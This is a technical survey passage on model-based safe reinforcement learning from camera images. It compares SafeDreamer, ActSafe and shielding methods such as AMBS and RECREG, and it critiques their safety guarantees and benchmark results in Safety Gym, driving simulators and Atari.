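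On PointPush1, BSRP-Lag was clearly better than both online variants. The best strategy is for the robot to wedge its front into a gap in the box and push it along quickly. BSRP-Lag's policy learned to do this, but both online variants had difficulty finding the strategy. Huang and colleagues blame the limited number and length of the planner's sequences, and 500 random sequences are unlikely to include such a precise manoeuvre. The lack of sequences from the reward-trained policy probably made it harder to find. The planner adds 25 of these to its 500 random ones in the low-dimensional tasks but none in the camera tasks, so it could not have used the manoeuvre even if that policy had learned it. Adding them in the camera tasks would be an easy test.

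On PointGoal2, OSRP-Lag was more conservative than OSRP, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the cost critic. The result is also consistent with a critic that overestimates cost because it predicts cost as if a policy that ignores safety will take over.

OSRP-Lag's advantage is in training, where its cost rate in the earlier version of the paper was 33.3% lower than OSRP's and 30.4% lower than BSRP-Lag's. That version capped the multiplier at 0.75. The later version changed the gains and lowered the cap to 0.1, and this weaker penalty may not give the same improvement. None of the variants is safe from the first step, because all of them begin with data from a random policy.

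Across the five camera tasks, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost, although Huang and colleagues ran both agents themselves, with a cost limit of 2.

### Racing and driving

Huang and colleagues also tried SafeDreamer in three driving simulators, always as BSRP-Lag. Online planning therefore has no results outside Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks.

| Simulator | Agent | Task score | Cost per episode |
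|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 reward | 0.04 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 reward | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 reward | 0.43 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 reward | 56.36 |
| MetaDrive | SafeDreamer | 100% arrival | 2.2 |
| MetaDrive | PPO with reward shaping | 72% arrival | 14.1 |

In Car-Racing, the agent sees the car from above and drives around a track that changes every episode. Each step in which a wheel skids adds a cost of 1, a rule modelled on the one in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. SafeDreamer almost stopped skidding within 200,000 steps, with a cost of 0.04 compared with 580 for DreamerV3, and lost less than 2% of the reward. This shows that careful driving in this task is nearly as fast as reckless driving and that SafeDreamer can learn it. It doesn't show whether SafeDreamer is better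 than other safe agents, because DreamerV3 has no cost limit and no reason to avoid skidding.

FormulaOne, a visual task in Safety-Gymnasium, involves a harder trade-off. The agent starts at one of seven checkpoints on a race track and has to reach a goal without touching barriers or fences. SafeDreamer's cost was close to zero after 1.5 million steps, and its reward was 21% below DreamerV3's. Some of the lost reward probably came from shortcuts along the barriers that a safe agent can't take. The comparison includes no other safe agent, so we can't tell how much of the loss was unavoidable.

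MetaDrive simulates road traffic and gives the agent a first-person image and numerical readings. Collisions and leaving the road incur a cost of 1 per step. After 4 million steps, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives. It learned to stop in front of dense traffic and drive on once the road cleared. Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a true success rate of about 75%. Huang and colleagues also trained and tested on the same road, changing only the positions of the other vehicles, so the result is weak evidence of how SafeDreamer would drive on unfamiliar roads. The average cost of 2.2 is slightly above the limit of 2 they use elsewhere, and far above the near-zero costs in the two racing simulators.

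## ActSafe: exploring where the model is uncertain, within a cost limit

SafeDreamer trains one world model and does not measure how uncertain that model is. ActSafe trains an ensemble of world models and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. It adds this disagreement to the predicted cost, so the agent treats unfamiliar situations as more dangerous. In the first stage of training, the disagreement is also the agent's reward, so the agent seeks out the least familiar situations it can visit without exceeding the cost limit. It starts learning the task in the second stage.

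### How caution can stop learning

Suppose a robot knows one safe route to its goal, a long detour around some clutter. A narrow gap through the clutter would be quicker and is also safe, but the robot has never been near it. A pessimistic agent rules out the gap because some plausible models predict a collision there. If it then maximises reward among the policies it considers safe, it takes the detour in every episode. It collects new data only on the detour, so its pessimistic estimate of the collision risk in the gap never falls.

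Optimism about reward, which LAMBDA uses, doesn't solve this. To learn about the gap, the robot may have to drive slowly along the edge of the clutter, which earns little reward under any model. In the ActSafe paper, As and colleagues argue that a safe agent must also explore to enlarge the set of policies it can show to be safe. Their earlier method, CERL, was a successor to LAMBDA that replaced SWAG with an ensemble. In the CERL paper, they divided safe exploration into estimating which policies are safe, improving the policy within that set, and expanding the set, and worked mainly on the first two.

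### The idealised algorithm

The theory describes a simpler agent than the one that learns from images. This agent observes the full state $x_t$, which changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=f^*(x_t,a_t)+w_t ,$$

where $f^*$ is unknown and $w_t$ is noise. The agent knows the reward and cost functions. As and colleagues assume the following.

- The dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz, so a small change in the state or action changes the next state by at most $L_f$ times as much, and the cost by at most $L_c$ times as much. Policies are continuous.
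- The noise is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_w$ and is independent from step to step.
- The agent starts with a non-empty set $\mathcal S_0$ of policies that are known to be safe.
- The true dynamics are smooth enough for a Gaussian process with a known kernel to model them, with a known bound on their complexity.

The last assumption gives the agent a well-calibrated model. After $n$ episodes, the model supplies a mean prediction $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$ for every state and action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the truth is within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the mean everywhere and in every episode. The functions that pass this test after episode $n$ form the set $\mathcal Q_n$, and those that have passed it after every episode so far form the set of plausible models $\mathcal M_n$. The pessimistic cost of a policy is the highest cost under any of them:

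$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi,f).$$

The safe set then grows by the rule

$$\mathcal S_n=\mathcal S_{n-1}\cup\big\{\pi:\;P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d\;\text{ for some }\pi'\in\mathcal S_{n-1}\big\}.$$

$D$ bounds how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between the actions that the two policies choose in state $x_t$, $T$ is the episode length and $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, then

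$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t}\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2C_{\max}\}+T\,C_{\max}\min\{L_f\Delta_t/\sigma_w,\,1\}\Big].$$

The first term covers the difference in cost between the actions themselves, and the second covers the different states they lead to. Every policy that joins the set is safe because

$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\;J_c(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\;\le\;P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\;\le\;d .$$

Suppose the limit is 25 and a starting policy has a true cost of 5. At first the plausible models differ so much that the policy's pessimistic cost is 24, and only policies within a distance of 1 count as safe. After more data its pessimistic cost falls to 8, and policies up to a distance of 17 count as safe. So the agent can learn that policies it has never run are safe by collecting data on a policy it already trusts. This doesn't work if the starting policy's true cost already equals the limit, because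 that leaves no room to add other policies.

In the expansion stage, the agent therefore runs whichever safe policy it expects to be most informative:

$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal S_n}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\big\|\sigma_{n-1}(x_t,\pi(x_t))\big\|\Big].$$

The second maximum is optimistic about the dynamics. The agent plans with the plausible model under which it would meet the most uncertainty.

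### What the theorem guarantees

Yarden As and colleagues prove two guarantees for ActSafe, both with probability at least $1-\delta$. First, every policy the agent runs during expansion satisfies the cost limit. Second, after enough episodes $n^*$, the agent can find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a reachable set. This set contains the policies that $H$ rounds of expansion would add to $\mathcal S_0$ if the agent knew the dynamics almost exactly.

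The reachable set may not contain the best safe policy overall. If every sequence of small changes from the starting policies to that policy passes through unsafe ones, the agent never reaches it.

The required number of episodes is the smallest $n^*$ for which

$$\frac{n^*}{\Gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\;\ge\;\frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,C^4}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{d_x\,\sigma_0^2}{\log(1+\sigma_0^2/\sigma_w^2)} .$$

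$\Gamma$ measures how much the agent can still learn from more data, $C$ combines the bounds on reward, cost and uncertainty, $\sigma_0$ is the uncertainty before any data, and $d_x$ is the number of state coordinates. With Safety Gym's 1,000-step episodes and $\varepsilon=25$, the factor $T^6/\varepsilon^2$ alone is about $10^{15}$. The expansion rule is similarly strict, since if $L_f$, $\sigma_w$ and $C_{\max}$ all equal 1, a distance of 17 lets the actions differ by only about 0.000017 per step. The theorem shows that expansion works in principle, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how long to explore. As and colleagues say that the algorithm is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions, and use it mainly as a guide.

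ActSafe tests the idea on a pendulum and a cart-pole (a cart with a pole hinged to it), using Gaussian processes. The agent explored for ten episodes and then planned a swing-up with the learned model. It incurred no cost while exploring, but it scored lower on the swing-up than less careful variants. Even these tests only approximate the theory, because the agent took the worst cost among several sampled trajectories as its pessimistic cost and used a large fixed penalty instead of the constraint.

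### The version that learns from images

The practical agent does not keep a list of safe policies. It treats any policy as safe if its worst cost over $\mathcal Q_n$ is within the limit:

$$\widehat{\mathcal S}_n=\big\{\pi:\;\max_{f\in\mathcal Q_n}J_c(\pi,f)\le d\big\}.$$

Yarden As and colleagues call this set a subset of $\mathcal S_n$. That isn't true in general, because a policy can have a low worst-case cost without being close to any policy in the old set. The safety argument still holds, since the true dynamics are in $\mathcal Q_n$ with high probability. But the proof of near-optimality depends on $D$, so it would need a new argument. Vignola and colleagues later proved near-optimality for an agent whose safe set depends directly on worst-case cost, by showing that a policy's total uncertainty changes smoothly as the policy changes.

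For images, $\mathcal Q_n$ becomes an ensemble of RSSMs. Given a latent state $s_t$ and an action, the $P$ members predict next states $\hat s^1_{t+1},\dots,\hat s^P_{t+1}$, and the variance of these predictions serves as the uncertainty:

$$\sigma_n^2(s_t,a_t)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\{\hat s^{\,p}_{t+1}\}_{p=1}^{P}\big).$$

The paper does not specify whether the $\hat s^p$ are the members' mean predictions or random draws from their predicted distributions. With random draws, the variance would include aleatoric uncertainty, as the spread of LAMBDA's five cost estimates does. The agent would then keep returning to scenes it can never predict, such as the edge of the camera's view.

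The imagined rollout continues from the prediction of one member, chosen at random at every step. Unlike LAMBDA's rollouts, which keep one set of weights throughout, these let the members' errors partly cancel, so ActSafe needs an explicit penalty for uncertainty. It uses one from MOPO, a method for learning from recorded data:

$$\widehat J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(\hat c_t+\kappa\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big].$$

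A large enough $\kappa$ makes $\widehat J_c$ an upper bound on the true cost when the model is well calibrated. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, derived a sufficient value for a similar penalty,

$$\kappa=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_x})\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\bar C$ bounds the cost and the kernel. If we take $\bar C=\beta=1$, the discount of 0.995 that LAMBDA uses, and a state of 30 numbers like PlaNet's random state, $\kappa$ is about $1300/\sigma_w$. The limit of 25 corresponds to a discounted cost of about 5, so even a policy with no predicted cost would need a disagreement per step below about 0.002% of the noise. Nearly every policy would fail. As and colleagues instead tune $\kappa$ as an ordinary setting, which gives up the bound.

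### One quantity as bonus and penalty

ActSafe trains in two stages and never adds the exploration bonus to the task reward. In the first stage the agent maximises total disagreement and ignores the task, and in the second it maximises predicted reward. The condition $\widehat J_c\le d$ applies in both stages.

In the first stage, the agent therefore looks for the same quantity that counts against its cost limit. Let $U$ be the total disagreement a policy expects to meet and $C_\pi$ its predicted cost. If both totals use the same discount, the agent maximises $U$ subject to

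$$C_\pi+\kappa\,U\le d .$$

With $d=25$ and $\kappa=10$, a policy with no predicted cost may accumulate a total disagreement of up to 2.5, while one with a predicted cost of 10 may accumulate only 1.5. So the agent prefers places that are unfamiliar but look harmless. As the ensemble learns about them, disagreement falls and policies that used to break the limit now satisfy it, so the safe set expands without any code that adds policies to it.

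Like LAMBDA's pessimism, this fails when all the models miss the same hazard, because the predicted cost and the penalty are then both near zero. At the start of training, the untrained models may instead disagree so much that no policy satisfies the limit. According to As and colleagues, ensuring safety with a randomly initialised network and no prior knowledge is impractical, so their agent first collects data without a cost penalty during a 200,000-step warm-up.

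The theorem assumes an initial safe policy, but the camera-based agent uses a warm-up instead, and several other assumptions also fail. The true dynamics are not among the handful of trained networks and may lie outside the spread of their predictions. The theory assumes that the agent observes a fixed state, but the RSSM infers its latent state from images, and the meaning of that latent state changes during training. The agent also has to learn the cost. Safety Gym's cost isn't Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. The guarantees therefore don't cover the camera-based agent, and the evidence for its safety comes from experiments.

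### The log barrier

LAMBDA's multiplier rises only after the estimated cost has passed the limit. ActSafe and CERL use LBSGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), which Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed for problems in which every intermediate solution has to be safe. It adds a term to the objective that falls towards minus infinity at the limit:

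$$B_\eta(\pi)=J_r(\pi)+\eta\log\big(d-\widehat J_c(\pi)\big),\qquad \nabla B_\eta=\nabla J_r-\frac{\eta}{d-\widehat J_c}\,\nabla\widehat J_c .$$

The fraction in the gradient acts as a weight on cost, like a Lagrange multiplier. With $\eta=0.1$, the weight is 0.01 when the estimated cost is 10 below the limit, 0.1 when it is 1 below, and 1 when it is 0.1 below, so the penalty becomes strong before the estimated cost exceeds the limit. In the first stage, total disagreement replaces $J_r$.

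In the CERL paper, As and colleagues write the barrier term with the opposite sign. That sign is correct when the agent minimises a loss, but when it maximises a reward, the term would pull the policy towards the cost limit.

A large update could still jump across the barrier, so LBSGD adapts its step size to the gradient of the cost and to a bound on how quickly that gradient can change. This keeps each update short of the limit. The survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) attributes the guarantee to the combination of the barrier, a safe starting point, and prescribed rules for step size and sampling. The starting point must be safe because the logarithm is undefined once the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

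Staying within the cost limit does not guarantee a good final policy. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, note that the original analysis would guarantee only an approximately stationary policy, one that small changes barely improve, and would need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples. Halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ would take 128 times as many samples. The result also depends on unbiased estimates of the objective, the cost and their gradients. A learned model with learned critics doesn't provide these, and As et al. write that they cannot formally satisfy the condition.

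The optimiser still seems to matter a great deal in practice. CERL combined LBSGD with an RSSM ensemble and no expansion stage. In tests against LAMBDA and CPO on three Point tasks with extra obstacles, with five seeds and 5 million steps, it was the only agent to stay within the limit throughout. CERL also estimated uncertainty differently from LAMBDA, so the optimiser may not be the only reason for the difference between them. In a cleaner test in the ActSafe paper, As and colleagues replaced LBSGD with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian and kept the same warm-up data. The changed agent broke the limit during training on the three Point tasks, while the original stayed within it and earned slightly less reward.

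### Safety during and after training on camera tasks

In their main comparison, As and colleagues trained ActSafe, LAMBDA, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag and CPO on three Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot: reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Each method had ten seeds, 5 million training steps, a cost limit of 25 and the same 200,000-step warm-up. ActSafe, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag also used the same ratio of learning updates to real steps. ActSafe used the older RSSM that LAMBDA uses, not the DreamerV3 model in SafeDreamer. The results are shown as learning curves, with no table of final scores.

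During training, ActSafe broke the cost limit much less than the other agents on all three tasks. As and colleagues measured this by running the current policy for 50 episodes after each training epoch, which shows whether each policy was safe on average. They do not report a cost rate, and the comparison leaves out the harm done during the warm-up.

That omission is small as a share of total harm. If the 200 warm-up episodes had an average cost of 50, they would add 10,000 to the total, while 4,800 later episodes at the limit would add 120,000. The omission matters more for a physical robot, where one bad collision can end the experiment. As and colleagues suggest collecting the warm-up data under supervision.

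At the end of training, ActSafe's policies were still within the cost limit but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA's, probably because the penalty for disagreement and the log barrier both keep the policy from using all of its allowed cost. BSRP-Lag generally did worse than both on reward and safety. This contradicts Huang and colleagues, who found that BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at a far lower cost.

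For the four-legged Doggo robot, As and colleagues report results on the goal and button tasks but omit box pushing because all the baselines failed at it. ActSafe stayed within the cost limit during training. Its reward was moderately below LAMBDA's but above CPO's and BSRP-Lag's.

The ActSafe paper also tests what happens when the robot's dynamics change. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of the goal task and then moved to a version with different motor gearing or floor damping. ActSafe adapted safely, but variants without LBSGD or without pessimism did not always. A simulator could therefore replace the warm-up on the real robot, if it is accurate enough for the ensemble's disagreement to cover the difference between simulated and real dynamics.

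In the last camera test, a simulated humanoid, viewed by a third-person camera, had to walk through a field of poles. A ready-made controller handled the walking. The robot incurred a cost of 1 for each pole it hit and for each fall. ActSafe exceeded the cost limit far less often than OPAX, an agent that seeks uncertainty without a cost limit, and was competitive with it on reward. This shows that ActSafe can run on a complex body, but a comparison with another safe agent would have been more informative.

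### Tasks with rare rewards

The expansion stage should help most when rewards are rare. Safety Gym normally rewards any progress towards the goal, which guides even an agent that never explores deliberately. As and colleagues removed much of this guidance from the three Point tasks. In the goal task, the robot earns reward for progress only within 0.45 distance units of the goal. In the button task, it earns reward only within 0.1 of the button. In box pushing, it earns reward for approaching the box only within 0.5 of it, but still earns reward for moving the box towards the goal at any distance.

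The ActSafe paper compares its method with a greedy agent that collected data only by pursuing the reward. ActSafe earned substantially more reward on all three tasks and broke the cost limit only once, on the goal task. This is the best evidence from Safety Gym for the expansion stage, but it doesn't show that the safe set had to grow. The greedy agent might have failed only because it rarely came across a reward, which can happen without any cost limit.

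Safety and exploration conflict more in a cart-pole task. The agent earns a reward only when the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre, is penalised for large actions, and incurs a cost whenever the cart leaves a central zone. The cost limit is 100 per 1,000-step episode. As and colleagues compared ActSafe with three alternatives.

| Agent | How it collects data | Result |
|---|---|---|
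| ActSafe | seeks disagreement within the limit, then reward | best policy |
| Optimistic | seeks reward plus a bonus for disagreement | useful policy, but worse than ActSafe's |
| Uniform | starts with random actions, ignoring safety | no useful policy |
| Greedy | seeks reward only | no useful policy |

The random agent failed even though it was free to go anywhere. Random actions rarely swing a pole upright, so the model had little training data about the states that mattered.

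The cost limit helped exploration here. After 1 million exploration steps, as many as ActSafe took, OPAX had not learned the dynamics well enough to recover an optimal policy. It did so with 1.25 million steps. According to As and colleagues, OPAX spent time on unsafe states, while the limit confined ActSafe to a smaller region that contained the reward. The same confinement could slow learning where good policies run close to hazards.

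### Whether exploration needs its own stage

Wendl and colleagues, who include three of ActSafe's authors, criticise the separate expansion stage because the agent wastes computation and real steps learning a policy unrelated to its task. ActSafe's theorem also covers only the final policy's return, so the agent's return may be arbitrarily low while it explores.

Wendl and colleagues' own agent, SOOPER, adds a disagreement bonus to the task reward from the beginning. It needs a conservative policy in advance, from a simulator or recorded data. At every step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the conservative policy takes over. When the total would reach the limit, it hands control to that policy. They prove that SOOPER's average shortfall in return per episode shrinks towards zero, which ActSafe's theorem does not show. In a cart-pole test from images,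 with a pretrained image encoder, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit and came close to the best possible return.

Vignola and colleagues treat exploration as a constraint. Their agent maximises reward but must also encounter a minimum amount of model uncertainty in each episode, so it departs from the most rewarding policy only when that policy would fall short of this minimum. In a pendulum test with Gaussian processes and five seeds, it reached a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes before maximising reward.

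These results are consistent with ActSafe's lead over the optimistic agent on the sparse cart-pole task. The pendulum task gives a graded reward at every step, so an agent that ignores reward for several episodes loses return and useful guidance, whereas it loses little when rewards are rare. The separate stage is therefore easiest to justify on sparse tasks, and a designer still has to choose its length by hand.

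## Shielding: checking imagined futures before acting

SOOPER hands control to a conservative policy once its estimate of future cost reaches the limit. Shielding uses this kind of handover as its main safety mechanism. A task policy proposes an action, the world model predicts what would follow, and a backup policy takes over if the estimated chance of an unsafe step is too high. The task policy does not have to be safe on its own, because the shield checks every action during and after training.

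Shields come from formal verification, in which engineers use an exact description of a system to prove that it behaves correctly. The first shields for reinforcement learning needed a description of all the dynamics that matter for safety, and with it they could prevent violations from the first step. A robot with only a camera has no such description. A later shield for Atari games used each game's own simulator to look five steps ahead, so it works only where a simulator already exists.

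### Replacing the simulator with a world model

In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) used a learned model instead and called the method latent shielding. They gave a Dreamer agent an extra head that classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe. In image-based tasks, the agent imagines 20 futures before acting. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the agent's own policy plus a little noise. If too many of them reach an unsafe state, the shield tries other actions until it finds one with a safe imagined future. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

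If an untrained classifier labels every state unsafe, a shield like this keeps the agent away from the data that would correct the classifier. He et al. therefore leave the shield off until the classifier's loss levels off. Over the first 100 episodes, agents with this delay earned more reward than agents without it. However, the delay leaves the agent unprotected early in training, when its model is least accurate.

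In the image-based test, the agent sees a grid world as a 64×64 picture and has to reach targets while avoiding red squares. The results are averages over five seeds.

| Grid | Agent | Test reward | Violations per test episode | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | unshielded | 13,148 | 2.25 | 2,306 |
| Fixed | shielded | 15,067 | 0.30 | 1,262 |
| Generated | unshielded | 6,825 | 33.7 | 15,309 |
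| Generated | shielded | 8,084 | 4.50 | 14,018 |

On generated grids, the shield cut test violations by 87% but training violations by only 8%, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds. The shielded agent also received a punishment instead of its reward whenever it broke the rule or the shield intervened, so some of the improvement may come from the punishment.

The shield checked only two steps ahead, which is enough in a grid where the agent can stop at once. For a robot with momentum, it would need to check further ahead. The other task in He et al., a car approaching a cliff, gives the agent its speed and distance as two numbers, so it doesn't test learning from images.

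### The probability that AMBS estimates

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaced the search for another action with a learned backup policy, which trains on imagined rollouts to minimise cost, ignoring reward. It also dropped the delayed start and the punishment. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) then turned the method into a general framework, AMBS, with DreamerV3 as the world model.

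AMBS estimates the probability that the next $n$ steps are all safe if the task policy $\pi$ stays in control:

$$\mu(s)=\Pr\big[s_0,s_1,\dots,s_n\ \text{all safe}\;\big|\;s_0=s,\;\pi\big].$$

The task policy may act if $\mu(s)\ge 1-\Delta$. Nobody can compute $\mu$ exactly for a large network, so the shield draws $m$ imagined rollouts from the current latent state and estimates $\mu$ as the share that stay safe, $\tilde\mu=\frac1m\sum_i X_i$, where $X_i$ is 1 for a safe rollout and 0 otherwise. To allow for an estimation error of up to $\varepsilon$, the shield requires $\tilde\mu\ge 1-\Delta+\varepsilon$.

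In the experiments, $\Delta=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.09$ and $m=512$, so at least 99% of the rollouts must be safe. The shield allows the action if at most five rollouts are unsafe and overrides it otherwise. This is much stricter than the 10% risk that the rule formally allows. Each decision takes 7,680 imagined steps, about a sixth of what SafeDreamer's online planner uses.

The condition covers only the next 30 steps. A 1,000-step episode contains about 33 such windows, and a policy with a 10% risk of violating the constraint in each would have a 97% chance of at least one violation.

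### What the sample-size bound covers

If the rollouts came from the real environment, the estimate would be within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws can be from its mean. With $\varepsilon=0.09$ and $\delta=0.01$ it requires at least 328 rollouts, so 512 are enough. The bound covers only sampling error.

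For rollouts from a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli proved a second bound, $m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$. It requires four times as many rollouts because half of the tolerance is now reserved for errors in the model. With the same numbers, the minimum is 1,309 rollouts. The agent draws 512, which lowers the confidence given by the formula from 99% to 75%.

The second bound also assumes that the model is very accurate. In every state, the model's distribution over next states must be within $\varepsilon/n$ of the real one in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. With a 30-step look-ahead, the model's estimate of the chance of entering a hazard on the next step can be off by at most 0.3 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong, and suggest that it may only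 need to hold in states that matter for safety.

The printed allowance is also twice as large as it should be. Suppose the real chance of a violation is 0.3 percentage points higher at every step than the model predicts. Over 30 steps the gap grows to about 8.6 points. That uses up nearly all of the 9-point tolerance, although the proof reserves half of it for sampling error. An allowance of $\varepsilon/(2n)$ repairs the proof.

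Goodall and Belardinelli also calculated how much data it takes to learn a model this accurate when states are countable. In a grid world with four moves and four possible next squares, their formula requires about 14 million tries of each move in each square, even with the larger allowance.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, restated the condition as a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$, which does imply the smaller allowance. At their settings, this limit is 0.0000045 nats (the natural unit of KL divergence). They justify using DreamerV3 by noting that its training loss reduces a divergence that bounds this one from above. But DreamerV3 stops reducing that divergence once it falls below 1 nat, which is more than 200,000 times the limit. Training the model as usual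 therefore gives no reason to think the condition holds.

Drawing more rollouts doesn't help when the model is wrong. All 512 come from one set of weights, so they share its errors, and their spread contains no epistemic uncertainty. A shield would need a separate, calibrated detector to detect unfamiliar situations, which latent safety filters add.

### Critics beyond the end of the rollout

Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the need for a long look-ahead with a robot that can see two squares ahead. It steps onto a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid, and by the time the acid is within two squares, no action can save the robot.

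AMBS stops its rollouts at 15 steps, as LAMBDA and SafeDreamer do, and uses safety critics to extend the check to 30. Every unsafe state costs $C$, and the critics treat the first violation as the end of the episode, so they should never predict more than $C$. A rollout counts as safe if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{t-1}\hat c_t+\min\{v_1,v_2\}\;<\;\gamma^{T-1}C ,$$

where $H=15$, $T=30$, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two critics' estimates at the last imagined state. The threshold works because discounting makes distant violations cheaper. With $C=10$ and $\gamma=0.997$, a violation on the first step costs 10 and one on step 30 costs 9.17, so any total below 9.17 means that no violation falls within 30 steps.

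This reasoning is correct when the future is certain, but a critic predicts an average over possible futures. A state with a 50% chance of a violation on the next step has a value of about 5, so the check treats a rollout that ends there as safe. Past the fifteenth step, the check therefore detects only violations that are more than about 90% likely.

Taking the minimum of the two critics also helps keep the shield from being too conservative, which is why Goodall and Belardinelli do it. LAMBDA instead takes the maximum of its cost estimates to limit the risks its policy takes.

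### Fewer violations on Atari

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games with safety rules such as "don't crash the car" or "don't run out of oxygen". The agents learned from screen images, and each trained for 10 million steps with a single seed. One baseline was DreamerV3 with the augmented Lagrangian that LAMBDA uses.

| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 | Violations, Lagrangian | Violations, AMBS | Best score, DreamerV3 | Best score, AMBS |
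|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

AMBS had the fewest violations of the three agents in every game, 21% to 97% fewer than DreamerV3. The scores are less reliable because each is from the best single episode of one run. In the earlier Atari experiments with DreamerV2, the shielded agent's best Seaquest score was 38% lower than the unshielded agent's, while the 2023 AMBS run's best score was thirty times higher than DreamerV3's.

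These games also favor shielding. A player who gets hit loses a life and the points that would have followed, so safe play and high scores mostly go together, as Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge. In Safety Gym, by contrast, the quickest way to a goal often leads through a hazard.

### When the task policy fights the shield

In the 2024 experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli moved AMBS to three Safety Gym tasks. The agents see 64×64 colour images and have no lidar.

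Plain AMBS had very uneven returns on these tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the two policies work against each other. The task policy heads straight for the goal through a hazard, the shield brakes, and the task policy heads for the hazard again. Because the task policy trains on imagined reward without the shield, it never learns that the shield will block this route.

They therefore added a penalty to the task policy's training. If $G$ is the reward return of an imagined rollout and $G^C$ its cost return, the simplest version replaces $G$ with $G-\alpha G^C$ for a fixed $\alpha$. A version called PLPG also shrinks the reward signal for actions that lower the backup policy's chances of staying safe.

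The third version, COPT, aims to scale the reward signal of a whole rollout to zero if it contains a violation. With the published settings, however, a rollout keeps about 72% of its reward signal if it has no violations, about half if it has one unsafe step, and about 2% if it has five.

The table compares the simple penalty with the augmented Lagrangian, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Steps | Return, AMBS | Return, Lagrangian | Violations, AMBS | Violations, Lagrangian |
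|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 17.3 | 19.2 | 9,354 | 24,996 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 10.6 | 15.8 | 29,720 | 52,157 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 8.9 | 11.2 | 11,423 | 28,639 |

AMBS cut violations by roughly half or more, but it also reduced return by about 10% on PointGoal1 and a third on PointGoal2, where hazards are dense and a cautious robot makes slow progress. No agent seems to have finished learning PointGoal2 in 1.5 million steps. The other two penalties, PLPG and COPT, gave similar results in these short runs. Over 10 million steps on PointGoal1, the simple penalty became unstable, while PLPG and COPT remained stable.

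The shield may explain only part of AMBS's results. AMBS's task policy trained with a full-strength penalty from the first update, while the Lagrange multiplier started at 0.01 and had to grow. The comparison doesn't include an agent with the fixed penalty and no shield, which would show how much the shield contributes.

The shield also doesn't protect the robot early in training, because the world model, the critics and the backup policy all start untrained. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this leaves few guarantees at first. In the 10-million-step runs on PointGoal1, the AMBS agents each had between 17,000 and 19,000 violations, typically about half or more of them in the first million steps.

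### RECREG: checking the backup policy instead

AMBS imagines what happens if the task policy stays in control, which is a poor guide to when the backup policy must take over. If the task policy is driving towards a hazard 20 steps away and would cross it, AMBS hands over at once, although the robot could safely continue for another 10 steps and then turn. AMBS also does not check that the backup policy can avoid the hazard before handing over.

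*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) changed the imagined future to one in which the robot takes the proposed action once and then follows the backup policy. The shield accepts the action if the estimated chance of a violation is below an allowance $\epsilon_t$. Accepted actions should therefore leave the robot in a state from which the backup policy can keep it safe.

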